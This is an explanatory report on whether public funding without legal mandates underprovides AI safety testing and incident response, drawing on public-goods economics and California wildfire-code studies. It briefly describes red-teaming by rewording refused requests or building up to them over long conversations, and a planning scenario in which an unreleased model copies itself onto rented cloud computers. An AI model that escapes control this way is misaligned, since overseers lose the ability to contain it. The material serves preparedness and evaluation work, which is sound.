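# Whether public funding without legal mandates leaves AI incident response and safety evaluation underprovided

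## What is being funded, what counts as a mandate, and how a shortfall would show

Several governments now fund tests of advanced AI models, and some fund plans and exercises for responding to serious damage caused by an AI system. Most of this work has no legal mandate. Developers usually take part by choice, agencies rarely have to maintain a minimum level of readiness, and funding may not be renewed the following year.

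The two best-known testing bodies are American and British. The American one is part of the Commerce Department. President Biden's administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and President Trump's renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, as Tom's Hardware recounted in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In autumn 2026 it was officially renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though CAISI is still the more familiar abbreviation. The British body is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both test models by agreement with the companies that build them, so a company can refuse.

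Whether this leaves too little testing and too little readiness is partly a question about public goods. A public good benefits people who did not pay for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Suppose a tester finds that a new model will help strangers break into hospital computers, and the developer fixes it before release. Every hospital is safer, though none of them paid, and protecting one does not reduce the protection of the others. Economists expect such goods to be underprovided, meaning that one more unit would be worth more to society than it would cost. The size of a budget alone does not show whether this is happening.

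### Safety evaluation and incident response

Safety evaluation means testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities, dangerous behaviour or weak safeguards. For example, an evaluator might try to get an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack. If the model refuses a direct request, the evaluator rewords it or builds up to it over a long conversation, since the model may then comply. This is usually called red-teaming, and Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes how the big developers do it. Evaluators also want to know what a model could do if its safeguards failed altogether, so developers often give them versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, according to a May 2026 announcement by CAISI. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then.

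Incident response covers detecting, containing, investigating and recovering from harm caused by an AI system, along with the plans, staff and exercises this needs. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Somebody has to notice, and some agency has to be responsible for the problem, know whom to consult, and have the legal power to make the cloud company switch the machines off. Nobody can arrange all of that on the day, so much of the work has to be done beforehand.

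In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran two tabletop exercises on AI, in which participants talked through a simulated emergency. Microsoft and OpenAI joined the first. CISA then used the results to write a guide to sharing information about AI incidents. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) describes the exercises and recommends that the government define an AI incident. The term might cover an attack on an AI system, an attack that uses one, or a malfunction that spreads into something like the power grid. A broader definition would make any shortfall look larger at a given level of readiness. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, adds that response capacity is partly preventive, because an operator that has no inventory of its AI systems, or is unsure who has authority over them, is more exposed to intrusion.

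Developers, third-party evaluators and governments can all supply this work. Business Standard reported in November 2026 that much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the models. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside both the developer and the government that tests models or audits developers. The Federation of American Scientists complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on the companies' own tests or on vendors the companies picked. Governments bring security clearances, which is one reason Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, gives for why outside testers cannot replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

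Responsibility for incidents is divided differently. Egan and colleagues expect AI companies and the firms that rent out computing power to be among the first to detect an incident, while a hospital or water utility has to restore its own systems whoever caused the damage.

Anyone outside the developer needs access, which here means the developer's permission to test its models or inspect its records. Hiring excellent testers does not by itself give a government this access.

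### The forms public money takes

An annual appropriation is a sum that the legislature votes for one year. CAISI is funded mainly by one, of $10 million in fiscal 2026. An authorisation permits spending up to some figure but provides no money, and news reports about AI budgets often confuse the two. CAISI has also had a loan of $10 million over two years from a federal technology fund, so *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by Transformer, puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million. A loan lets an agency start sooner but normally has to be repaid from later budgets.

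Grants give money to outside organisations, such as cities, universities or testing firms. In a competitive grant, applicants write proposals and the agency funds the ones it ranks highest. This favours applicants who are good at writing proposals, and the places least prepared for an emergency may also be the worst at writing them. A cost-shared grant pays a percentage of the total, called the cost share, and the recipient pays the rest. At a cost share of 75 percent, a city that wants a $400,000 exercise programme receives $300,000 and has to find $100,000.

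Industry can also pay, through fees or levies. A fee is the price of a particular service, such as a licence or a test. A levy is a compulsory charge on an industry to fund oversight or preparedness, and a firm owes it whether or not it uses the service.

When the government pays for something, others may spend less on it. This is called crowding out, and it means that total spending may rise by less than the public contribution, or not at all. If a city receives a $1 million grant for emergency planning and cuts its own planning budget by $600,000, total spending on planning rises by only $400,000, although the grant records will show $1 million.

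### The forms a mandate takes

A mandate is a legal duty on a company or government body to do something or to maintain a minimum level of it. The American AI Security Act, a bill that Gottheimer and the New York Republican Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, would place one on developers. They would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain powerful models before release, and could generally release them only after carrying out the agency's recommendations.

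A duty can also bind a government body. For instance, a law might require an agency to test every model above a certain capability or to hold an exercise each year. Transformer reported that, in mid-2026, no statute set out CAISI's tasks and neither federal agencies nor AI companies were legally obliged to listen to it.

Grant conditions are a borderline case of a mandate. A state that takes federal money for emergency planning may have to write a plan to a federal template, but it could have turned the money down. Under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995, a duty that arises from accepting federal assistance usually does not count as a mandate, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act* (2023). State officials who have built their budgets around a grant tend to regard its conditions as mandates anyway.

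An unfunded mandate is a requirement that comes with no money for those who must carry it out. *Unfunded Mandates Reform Act Summarized* (Bea and Beth, 2004) gives much the same everyday meaning, with governments imposing the requirement. The 1995 Act uses a more technical definition, which covers duties on private companies as well as on states and cities, and also counts a cut in the funds authorised for meeting an earlier duty. The Congressional Budget Office must estimate the cost of a mandate once its direct cost passes a threshold, which in 2023 was $99 million a year for duties on other governments and $198 million for duties on the private sector. A testing requirement that cost AI developers a few million dollars each would fall far below the private-sector threshold but would still be unfunded in the ordinary sense.

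### How money and duty combine

Money and duties can each be present or absent, which gives four arrangements.

| | No legal duty | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| No public money | A developer tests its own models because it chooses to | A law requires incident reports, but no agency gets staff to act on them |
| Public money | CAISI and UK AISI test models by agreement | The US road safety agency crash-tests cars and sets binding standards |

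American policy on testing falls mostly in the bottom left. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 told agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' early access to their models, and stated that it authorised no compulsory licensing or clearance. The car example comes from the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). In that example, government researchers run the tests, publish the data and write the standards that manufacturers must meet.

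Real arrangements are more complicated than the table, because a law can place a duty on the developer while any funding goes to the agency that reviews its models. For example, the American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more, and would let the developer release it if the government didn't finish in time. The review would work as a safety check only if there were enough reviewers to meet that deadline; otherwise, a developer could wait for it to pass and release the model before the review was complete.

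### How a shortfall would show

Nobody can observe the point at which more testing or readiness stops being worth its cost, so people use indirect measures, and each can mislead.

The most direct way to show a shortfall is to estimate need. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who sponsored a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, told a hearing in July 2026 that it would eventually need closer to $100 million a year. The bill provided $20 million. He had proposed the larger figure as an amendment but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. More systematic estimates start from imagined emergencies and list the capabilities a government would need in each, so the results depend heavily on who chooses the scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues point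 out that 12 of the 15 planning scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities from the 2000s concerned terrorism, which skewed the list. Such lists also include far more than any realistic budget could cover, and an unmet item shows only that somebody could use that capability.

In their pilot, the team rated 13 government capabilities against a set of AI crises and found that some scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system required up to 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitute for any of them. The ratings are preliminary, and the team made them itself. If they are roughly right, though, having half the capabilities could be much less than half as useful as having them all, and a small increase in spending might add almost nothing to readiness until the last capabilities were in place.

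The Associated Press put CAISI's annual allocation at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, while Transformer gave the British institute almost six times CAISI's funding. The ratios probably differ because of the loan, since eight times $10 million and just under six times $15 million both imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. Although comparison with peers looks more objective, even a precise ratio would not show whether Britain spends too much or both countries spend too little. The comparison is harder still because safety evaluation is a public good. When UK AISI finds a flaw in an American model, that protects Americans too.

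Some comparisons look at countries' arrangements instead of their budgets. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined 24 countries and found relatively stable arrangements for incident response in about 40 percent of them, for red-teaming and safety audits in somewhat fewer, and for reporting incidents and near misses in only six. Because it used public documents, it could overrate a country that has published a plan but has nobody to carry it out, or underrate one whose competent agency discloses little.

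Avoided losses come closest to the definition of underprovision because they can be compared with what a measure costs, but estimating them requires knowing how likely a disaster is. Suppose a programme costs $10 million a year and cuts the risk of a $10 billion disaster by a fifth. If the yearly risk was 1 percent, the programme prevents $20 million of expected loss a year, twice its cost. If the risk was 0.1 percent, it prevents only $2 million and looks like waste. Expert opinion on AI disasters is far from settling which probability is closer to the truth. A programme can also be well worth its total cost without being underprovided, because underprovision depends on what the next million dollars would achieve, which may be little.

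Failures in real events persuade politicians, but they are easy to misread. Mengesha and colleagues note that an influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not allow for people who spread a disease without symptoms, and they worked badly against COVID-19. At least part of the problem was that the government had prepared for the wrong thing, which a larger budget for the same plan would not have fixed. A lack of authority can also be the problem. When the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, CAISI had apparently tested the technology only days before, but Transformer reports that CAISI's findings had little influence on the decision. Years without an incident are no better as evidence, because a badly prepared country can be lucky for a long time.

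### Four answers

One answer is that more money is enough. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told the July hearing that CAISI would benefit from more resources, mainly because the people it needs can earn far more in industry.

Others argue that legal duties are necessary because funding cannot secure access. Gottheimer wants compulsory reviews for this reason. Egan and colleagues would start with voluntary arrangements but want a plan for mandatory testing ready, because they expect companies to share less as the disadvantages of openness grow.

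A third camp worries that legal duties without funding produce little more than paperwork. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a law requiring incident reports does little unless the agency that receives them can investigate the incidents, contain them and repair the damage.

The remaining view is that private incentives already produce enough incident response and safety evaluation, since a developer whose model causes a disaster stands to lose customers and face lawsuits. The growth of in-house testing is consistent with this view. Egan and colleagues reject it because they think companies lack both the national security expertise and the commercial incentive to manage risks that fall on the country as a whole.

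## Economic theory on when public money is enough

Economic theory predicts that private incentives alone will produce some safety evaluation, but too little. Public money may not make up the difference, because it may displace private spending.

### Four companies and a shared supply of tests

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Four companies benefit from the same supply of AI safety evaluation, perhaps because they all build products on the same few models. G is the total amount of evaluation, whoever pays for it, in units that cost 1 each. Each company gains 10·ln(G), where ln is the natural logarithm, so one more unit is worth about 10/G to each company, and this value falls as G grows.

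A company acting alone buys until the benefit of one more unit, 10/G, falls to its cost of 1, which happens at G = 10. Each company benefits as much from units the others buy as from its own, so the four companies together also stop at 10.

The best total is G = 40, where the combined value of one more unit to all four companies, 40/G, equals its cost. Going from 10 to 40 would cost 30 and be worth about 55 to the group, but only about 14 to any one company, so none would pay for it alone. The economist Paul Samuelson gave the general rule in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954) that the supply of a public good is best when everyone's benefits from one more unit add up to its cost.

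Now suppose the government buys 6 units. The companies still aren't willing to pay for anything beyond a total of 10, so they buy 4 and the total stays at 10. If the government buys 25, another unit is worth only 0.4 to each company, so they buy nothing. The government's 25 units therefore raise the total by only 15. The University of Pisa lecture notes *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) give the more general result that public provision changes the total only once it has completely displaced private provision.

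A subsidy instead lowers the price companies pay. If the government pays 75 percent of the cost of each unit, a company pays 0.25 and keeps buying until 10/G falls to 0.25. The total then reaches its best level, G = 40, without a mandate.

| | Government buys | Companies buy | Total | Cost to government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Small purchase | 6 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Large purchase | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
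| 75 percent subsidy | 0 | 40 | 40 | 30 |

The right subsidy rate here is 75 percent because each company receives a quarter of the benefit and so should pay a quarter of the cost. If hospitals and the general public also benefit, the best total is higher, and reaching it requires a larger subsidy.

Mandates can also crowd out voluntary supply. If a law made one company supply 6 units, the other three could cut back to 4 between them, and the total would still be 10. To reach 40, the law would have to require 10 units from each company.

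### Who pays for the subsidy

The subsidy raises the supply to 40 units only if somebody other than the four companies pays for it. In *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods*, Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996) studied the case where the contributors' own taxes fund the subsidy. Each company then knows that buying another unit will raise its tax bill a little. If the four share the tax equally, a unit costs each buyer 0.25 after the subsidy plus about 0.19 in extra tax, and the total supply is about 23 units, still more than double the original 10. Andreoni and Bergstrom proved that under fairly ordinary assumptions a higher subsidy rate always increases the supply.

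Their result depends on how the government balances its budget. They also describe an arrangement in which the government fixes its taxes in advance, pays the subsidy out of the revenue and spends the rest on the public good. If the testing agency in the illustration has a fixed budget of 8 and offers the same 75 percent subsidy, the companies buy 8 units and collect 6 in subsidies, which leaves the agency enough to buy 2. The total is again 10. Each extra unit a company buys takes 0.75 away from the agency's own testing, so the company pays 0.25 to raise the total by 0.25, the same price per unit it faced without a subsidy. An agency that divides a capped appropriation between grants and in-house tests is in roughly this position.

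### Why crowding out is usually partial

*The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* (Warr, 1983) made prominent the idea that private contributors can undo a government's policy. If a government takes $1 million from one contributor and gives it to another, the first contributes $1 million less to the public good and the second contributes $1 million more. Total contributions and everyone's other spending stay the same, even if the two have quite different tastes. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) generalised the result and analysed how far public provision crowds out private contributions.

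The result has strict conditions, though. Everyone affected must already be contributing, and nobody can lose more than they had been contributing. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) explain in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* that moving money from non-contributors to contributors can raise the total. Most taxpayers spend nothing on AI testing, so a programme funded from general taxation doesn't meet the conditions. The offset is still complete in the illustration because the value a company puts on testing there does not depend on its wealth, a case that MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Goods* covers. Without that assumption, companies that escape the tax would usually keep up part of their spending.

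People may care about how much they give as well as the total. In *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, Andreoni (1990) suggested that donors respond to social pressure and guilt, and enjoy a "warm glow" from giving. A government contribution is a poor substitute for that feeling, so donors reduce their own giving by less than the government contributes.

Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, tested whether people give less to a public good when taxes also fund it. The subjects were 108 economics students in groups of three. Each student had seven tokens and chose how many to put into a shared fund. Students maximizing their own payoffs would contribute three each, but the group would do best if everyone contributed six. In another version, two of each student's tokens went into the fund automatically, as a tax, and students chose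 how many to add. Under complete crowding out, the average contribution, including the tax, would have stayed the same. It rose by 0.57 tokens, which means students cut their voluntary contributions by 71.5 percent of the tax. Earlier estimates from real donations were much lower, between 5 and 28 percent.

AI companies probably don't feel much warm glow, but a developer benefits privately from its own tests, which help it fix its product and give it results to show customers and insurers. A government test of the same model provides only some of these benefits, which is a reason to expect public funding not to crowd out private testing completely. General research on testing methods brings a company fewer private benefits, so public funding may crowd it out more easily.

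### Grants to cities and states

Governments give much of their emergency readiness money to other governments instead of companies. In the standard theory, a city should treat an unconditional grant like a rise in its residents' incomes, since it can pass the money on by cutting taxes. *The Flypaper Effect* (Hines and Thaler, 1995) puts the predicted rise in spending at only 5 to 10 percent of the grant for most American states.

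In practice, grants usually raise local public spending much more than equal increases in personal income do. *The Flypaper Effect* (Inman, 2008) reports that an extra dollar of personal income typically raises this spending by 2 to 5 cents, while a dollar of grant raises it by between 30 cents and a full dollar. Economists call this the flypaper effect because the money sticks where it hits. There can still be a good deal of crowding out, since a city that spends 30 cents more for each dollar of grant has diverted the other 70 cents.

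Courant, Gramlich and Rubinfeld (1979), in *The Stimulative Effects of Intergovernmental Grants*, thought that politicians find it easier to avoid cutting taxes when a grant arrives than to raise them when residents get richer. Inman finds several technical explanations, such as researchers mistaking matching grants for unconditional ones, less convincing than the political explanation that voters can't control in detail what officials do with the money. Selection can also make a grant appear to have caused more spending than it did. If grants go to the places that offer to pay the largest share themselves, the recipients are places that already wanted to spend.

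The flypaper effect may also fade over time. Inman describes research on federal education aid in which school districts spent all of an increase in the first year but had returned most of it to taxpayers after three years. Helm and Stuhler (2024), in *The Dynamic Response of Municipal Budgets*, found that German municipalities took up to five years to adjust their spending to extra revenue and more than a decade to adjust their taxes, and concluded that the flypaper effect may be a short-run phenomenon. Other studies conflict. *Tax Responses in Local Public Finance* found that Swiss municipalities spent more and left tax rates unchanged, while Jaaidane and Larribeau (2025), in *When the Money Stops*, found that French municipalities on average used grants to replace local taxes. A grant for AI incident response could therefore look much more effective in its first year than in its fifth.

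### When the developer can refuse

In the illustration, anyone with money can buy more evaluation, but testing an unreleased model also requires access from its developer. If the available money would pay for M tests and the developer allows A, evaluators run the smaller number, min(M, A). With money for 25 tests and consent for 12, they run 12, and doubling the budget would not add any before release. They could spend the remaining money on testing the released version, but by then the public is already using it. If a developer publishes its model's weights, anyone can test the model without asking, but only after release.

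Payment can persuade a developer to agree to testing when its objection is to costs the government can cover, such as engineers' time and computing power. The government can also offer things the developer cannot get elsewhere, such as classified information about threats or a chance to sell to federal agencies.

Paying a developer to accept testing is much harder when it worries about what the tests will find. Suppose it sees a 10 percent chance that the tests will uncover a flaw and delay a release, costing it $200 million. Its expected loss is $20 million, more than CAISI's entire funding for 2026. A developer confident in its model might agree if the government covered only its staff costs. A fixed payment would therefore attract developers whose models least need testing, a problem economists call adverse selection. Raising the payment until every developer agreed would mean overpaying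 most of them.

A legal duty avoids this because it applies whether or not the developer is willing. However, it raises only A. If the law guarantees access for 25 tests and the agency has staff for 12, evaluators still run only 12. Consent also has some practical advantages, since a developer that wants to cooperate will explain how its model works, while one that is compelled may provide only what the law lists.

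### Expected rescue

Public funding for incident response can weaken preparation for incidents. James Buchanan described the general problem in *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975). A samaritan who would rather help than watch someone suffer will help even if that person did nothing to avoid trouble, so people who expect the help have less reason to avoid trouble.

Suppose a hospital group faces a 3 percent yearly chance of losing $100 million when an AI system fails. It could remove the risk by spending $2 million a year on backups and exercises. This would save it an expected $3 million a year, so it prepares. If it expects the government to cover 60 percent of any loss, its own expected saving falls to $1.2 million, which is less than the cost of preparing, so it doesn't prepare. Society then bears an expected loss of $3 million a year that could have been prevented for $2 million.

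Nobody would believe a government announcement that it will not help, because helping is the better choice once patients are in danger. The government could instead pay 60 percent of the cost of preparing. The hospitals would then spend $0.8 million to save themselves $1.2 million, so they would prepare again. The subsidy would cost the government $1.2 million a year, less than the $1.8 million it would otherwise expect to pay in rescues. A mandate would also get the hospitals to prepare, but at their own expense and only if they had the money.

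So it matters what the public money pays for. Subsidising preparation counteracts the expectation of rescue, whereas a well-funded federal response team may add to that expectation, however useful it is during an incident. Disaster grants provide some evidence of how much expected aid weakens preparation in practice.

### The weakest link

The illustration adds everyone's contributions together. Jack Hirshleifer's *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) considered public goods for which a simple sum is wrong. In its example, each resident of an imaginary low-lying island builds a section of the sea wall. The island is only as well protected as its lowest section, so building one section higher than the rest adds no protection.

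AI safety sometimes depends on the least careful developer. If several models can help with a cyberattack and one developer releases its model without testing, attackers can use that one. Incident response has similar cases. In a group of connected hospitals, for example, an intruder needs only one way in.

Suppose the four companies each gain 10·ln(L), where L is now the lowest level of testing among them, and each pays for its own testing. If the other three are at 7, a company gains nothing by going higher and loses by going lower, so it stays at 7. The same is true at 2 and at any other common level up to 10. The best level is 10, where the 40/L in benefits from raising all four companies by one unit equals the cost of 4. Voluntary supply can therefore be ideal, but companies that expect little of one another can stay at 2 indefinitely. A 75 percent subsidy wouldn't necessarily help,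 because a company would still gain nothing by moving up alone. A legal minimum of 10 would help, because each company could rely on the others to reach it.

If one company cares less about testing and gains only 4·ln(L), it will stop at 4 and keep everyone else at that level. The best common level is now 8.5. A subsidy of about 53 percent for this company alone would make it willing to go that high, while subsidizing the other three would achieve nothing. A competitive grant may fund the other three instead, if the strongest applicants win. A mandate would make a reluctant company raise its level, but a small hospital that can't afford the minimum would also need money.

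For what Hirshleifer calls "best-shot" goods, only the highest contribution counts. A new method for detecting deception in AI models is an example, because everyone can use it once one team has developed it. It makes sense to fund the most promising teams properly in this case, whereas requiring every company to run a small research programme would mostly duplicate work.

### Prices and quantities

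A subsidy sets a price and lets companies decide how much testing to do, while a mandate sets the amount and lets the cost vary. If the government knew every company's costs, it could reach the same result either way. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) analyzes which is better when the government doesn't know those costs.

Suppose an agency's best guess is that a developer should run 12 tests on each model. It can require 12, or offer a payment per test that would lead the developer to run 12 if costs were as expected. With the payment, the developer might run 10 tests if costs turned out high and 14 if they turned out low. Which policy comes closer to the ideal number depends on how quickly the value of another test falls as more are run. If it falls slowly, the ideal might be 10.4 tests with high costs and 13.6 with low costs, so the payment comes closer. If it falls steeply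 around 12, the ideal might be 11.6 with high costs and 12.4 with low costs, so the mandate comes closer.

In Weitzman's basic model, the expected advantage of setting a price over setting a quantity is σ²(c − b)/2c², where σ² measures uncertainty about costs, c is how steeply the cost of another unit rises, and b is how steeply its benefit falls. Setting a price is better when c is larger than b and worse when c is smaller. More uncertainty about costs increases the difference between the two but does not change which is better.

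In this model, uncertainty about how dangerous AI is does not by itself favour a mandate over a subsidy. Companies respond to their costs, so a mistake about the benefits affects both policies equally, unless costs and benefits tend to be high or low together. A threshold below which safety work is nearly useless would favour a mandate. Mengesha and colleagues' preliminary ratings suggest that preparation for loss-of-control emergencies has such a threshold. If the ratings are right, a fixed minimum is safer than a subsidy that might pay for only some of the necessary capabilities. Ordinary red-teaming may be different, since each extra week of testing could find a few more flaws without any single week being essential.

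### When money, duties or both would be enough

Public money alone is most likely to be enough where the people who would do the work are willing and mainly lack funds. Research on testing methods and testing of models with public weights both fit this well. The funding must still be large compared with what private parties already spend, or come as a subsidy that isn't drawn from the agency's own testing budget.

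A legal duty without public funding can work when the party that must act can afford to and the government has little to do afterwards. For example, a law might require a large developer to keep records of its models' activity and a tested procedure for shutting them down. The cost would be small compared with the developer's revenue. If safety depends heavily on the least careful developer, a weak-link problem, that would be another reason to hold all developers to a common minimum.

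Pre-release review by the government needs both money and a legal mandate, because it depends on the agency having staff and the developer giving them access. Readiness also needs both in places that are too poor to meet a minimum standard and might otherwise count on being rescued. The money could come from a levy on developers rather than from the public.

Theory cannot settle which of these situations is most common or how large the shortfall is. The best total of 40 came from invented benefits, and nobody has a comparable figure for real AI testing. If the true value of testing to each company were 30·ln(G), the four companies would supply 30 on their own and the best total would be 120. The models also assume that the government knows the right amount and will keep paying for it or enforcing it. An agency that makes a poor test the legal minimum could force every developer to spend money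 on the wrong thing, and an annual appropriation can disappear after companies have come to rely on it.

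## Statistical comparisons of required and voluntary protection against disasters

Governments have required protection against natural disasters in some cases and only encouraged it in others, and enough disasters have followed for researchers to compare the results. Most of the evidence concerns buildings. Fewer studies cover the emergency and land-use plans that states and the federal government require from cities, though these plans are closer to AI incident response than buildings are.

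### California's wildfire codes

In 1991 a firestorm in the Oakland Hills killed 25 people and caused $1.5 billion in damage. California responded in the mid-1990s by requiring fire-resistant roofs on new homes in hazardous areas. To earn the top rating, Class A, a roofing material must withstand a foot-square burning brand for 90 minutes in high wind without igniting. In 2008 the state added rules for walls, windows, vents and decks.

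California set the wildfire code wherever CAL FIRE, the state fire agency, does the firefighting. Cities with their own fire departments received a map of their most dangerous areas and could accept or reject it. Areas not on the map had no wildfire code, and Arizona, Colorado, Oregon and Washington had no statewide code.

Baylis and Boomhower (2026), in *Mandated versus Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters*, used this patchwork to measure the codes' effects. They found that homes built under the codes were much more likely to survive, and that the homes next door were also more likely to survive. The figures given here come from their 2021 working paper, which preceded the published article.

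They asked CAL FIRE and county tax assessors for lists of destroyed homes, then matched the lists with property records for all single-family homes inside the burned areas. The resulting data covered 55,408 homes in 112 wildfires between 2003 and 2020, 39 percent of which were destroyed. Including the surviving homes made it possible to compare whether newer homes survived more often. The team checked a random sample against aerial photographs and found that 99 percent of the recorded outcomes were correct.

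Baylis and Boomhower compared homes of different ages on the same street in the same fire, because new homes may stand on steeper ground or nearer to brush, which could make a comparison of all new homes with all old ones misleading. They also allowed for the slope and vegetation at each site. To check whether newer homes survive better simply because they are newer, they made the same comparison in places without codes.

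In the areas under the state code, homes built before 1998 burned down about as often as homes of that age in places without codes. Homes built under the state code between 1998 and 2007 were 11.2 percentage points less likely to burn down than the older homes in the state-code areas, and those built from 2008 to 2016 were 15.9 points less likely. In places without codes, newer homes were only slightly less likely to burn down than old ones, and the difference could have been chance. Subtracting this smaller improvement from the improvement under the state code gives an average effect of 13.1 points for the codes.

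The timing supports this reading. Destruction rates hardly varied with age among homes built before the mid-1990s, then fell quickly from about 35 percent to about 20 percent for homes built later. If anything, the estimate is too low, because some owners of older homes had since installed roofs that met the code.

*The Effects of Mandatory Investment in Wildfire Resilience* (NBER, 2022) found that a home built in 2008 or later was about 16 percentage points, or 40 percent, less likely to burn down than a 1990 home in the same fire. A news report reprinted by United Policyholders as *California's wildfire building codes make newer homes less likely to burn* overstated this result by saying the homes were 40 percent more likely to survive. If the chance of destruction falls from 40 percent to 24 percent, the chance of survival rises from 60 percent to 76 percent, an increase of just over a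 quarter.

The codes had almost as large an effect, 12.2 points, where cities could refuse them. By one count, 151 of 208 local governments accepted the state's map or said they already had equally strong rules. Some cities rejected the map because they feared the label would hurt property values, but adopted the building rules anyway. A state fire official said the agency didn't mind what label they used. Cities could choose whether to adopt the rules, but once a city did, every builder there had to comply.

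Places without codes still had wildfire policies. In the other four states, public agencies, fire chiefs and charities ran information and incentive programmes, such as Firewise USA, to persuade owners to protect their homes. The comparison is therefore fairly close to one between a mandate and modest public funding without a mandate. It provides little evidence about the effect of a subsidy covering most of the cost.

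### Why owners did not protect their own homes

Fire spreads from house to house, so one owner's precautions also protect the neighbours. Baylis and Boomhower found that having one pre-code home within 10 metres raised a home's chance of destruction by 2 percentage points, and having two or more raised it by 3.1 points. Nearby homes built under the codes added almost no risk. Beyond 30 or 40 metres, the age of neighbouring homes made no difference, so some other feature of the neighbourhood is unlikely to explain the effect.

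Neighbours benefited much less than the owner, though. From CAL FIRE's inspections, Baylis and Boomhower estimated that about a third of owners take these precautions when no code requires them. The 13.1-point average effect must therefore have come from the other two-thirds, so the precautions cut the risk by about 19.5 points (13.1/0.67) for a home that changed. The same adjustment gives a reduction of 3.4 points for each close neighbour. If there is one close neighbour, the owner who pays for the precautions gets 85 percent of the benefit.

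The theory of public goods explains only a small part of this shortfall. If owners had weighed their own benefits correctly, a 15 percent subsidy would have been enough to make up for the benefit to others that they ignored. But most owners in dangerous areas went without protection that would mainly have helped themselves. Baylis and Boomhower suggest that owners misjudge the risk, that insurers rarely reward protection, and that public disaster aid weakens the incentive to invest in it. A mandate can work despite all of these problems, whereas a small subsidy may not.

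California requires insurers to offer discounts for protected homes, which could in principle encourage owners to retrofit. But *From Risk to Reward* (Ludington, Liao and Walls, 2025) found that retrofits cost orders of magnitude more than owners save. Low premiums may not persuade people to buy insurance either. Wagner (2020) studied high-risk flood zones on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts and found that fewer than 60 percent of homeowners bought flood insurance, even though premiums were only two-thirds of expected payouts.

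Ge and colleagues (2026) found that when insurance premiums rise, wealthier households protect their homes more and poorer households protect them less, probably because the premium uses up money they would need for the work. A mandate on new homes avoids some of this problem because the cost becomes part of the purchase price. Buyers appear willing to pay it. According to *Wildfire risk and home prices* (2026), California homes built under the codes sell for more, and the difference roughly equals the cost of a basic set of fire protections.

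### When the wildfire codes are worth their cost

Baylis and Boomhower write the gain from a mandate, compared with leaving the choice to owners, in a form that simplifies to

gain = (1 − μ) × (B − C)

Here μ is the share of owners who would take the precautions without a mandate, B is the benefit if everyone takes them, including the benefit to neighbours, and C is the cost if everyone takes them. If nearly everyone would act voluntarily, the mandate changes little. If C exceeds B, the mandate makes people worse off, especially where few owners would have taken the precautions voluntarily.

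They estimate that the precautions add $15,660 to the cost of a new home, and that losing the home in a fire costs about $978,000, including the contents, temporary housing and clearing the site. If the home has no close neighbours and faces a 0.45 percent chance of a serious wildfire each year (about one every 220 years), cutting the risk of destruction in a wildfire by 19.5 percentage points saves an expected $860 a year. Over 40 years, discounted at 5 percent a year, those savings roughly equal the cost of the precautions. With four close neighbours, the precautions pay for themselves at a yearly wildfire risk of only 0.27 percent. Several California zip codes face a yearly risk of more than 2 percent.

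Retrofitting an existing home costs $62,760, about four times as much, so by the same arithmetic the risk must be about four times as high to justify it. Baylis and Boomhower conclude that full retrofits make sense only in the most dangerous areas.

These thresholds are approximate. Other estimates of the cost for a new home range from zero, because the fire-resistant siding is cheaper than ordinary siding, to $29,429. The calculation also leaves out savings on firefighting and the value of certainty to underinsured owners, both of which favour the codes. But some owners may strongly dislike the materials or landscaping that the code requires. The estimate that a third would act voluntarily comes from limited inspection data.

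Building codes can work even while wildfire losses rise. *The percentage of homes surviving California wildfires is dropping* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that wildfires destroyed about 3 percent of the California homes they reached at the turn of the century and 18 percent by 2020. Fires had become larger and more intense, and 80 percent of the properties built between 2020 and 2022 were in high-risk areas, compared with 28 percent of those built in the 1920s. Despite the statewide trend, the comparison of homes on the same street suggests that the newer ones would have done considerably worse without the codes.

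The evidence is weaker for the 2008 rules than for the roofing rules of the 1990s, because fewer homes built since 2008 have been through a fire. Wildfire Today's *Data shows building codes can reduce vulnerability of homes in wildfires* also covers research on the 2018 Camp Fire, in which nearby burned buildings and tree cover were better predictors of whether a home survived than the 2008 code was. This is broadly consistent with Baylis and Boomhower's results, since most of the improvement they measured came with the earlier roofing rules.

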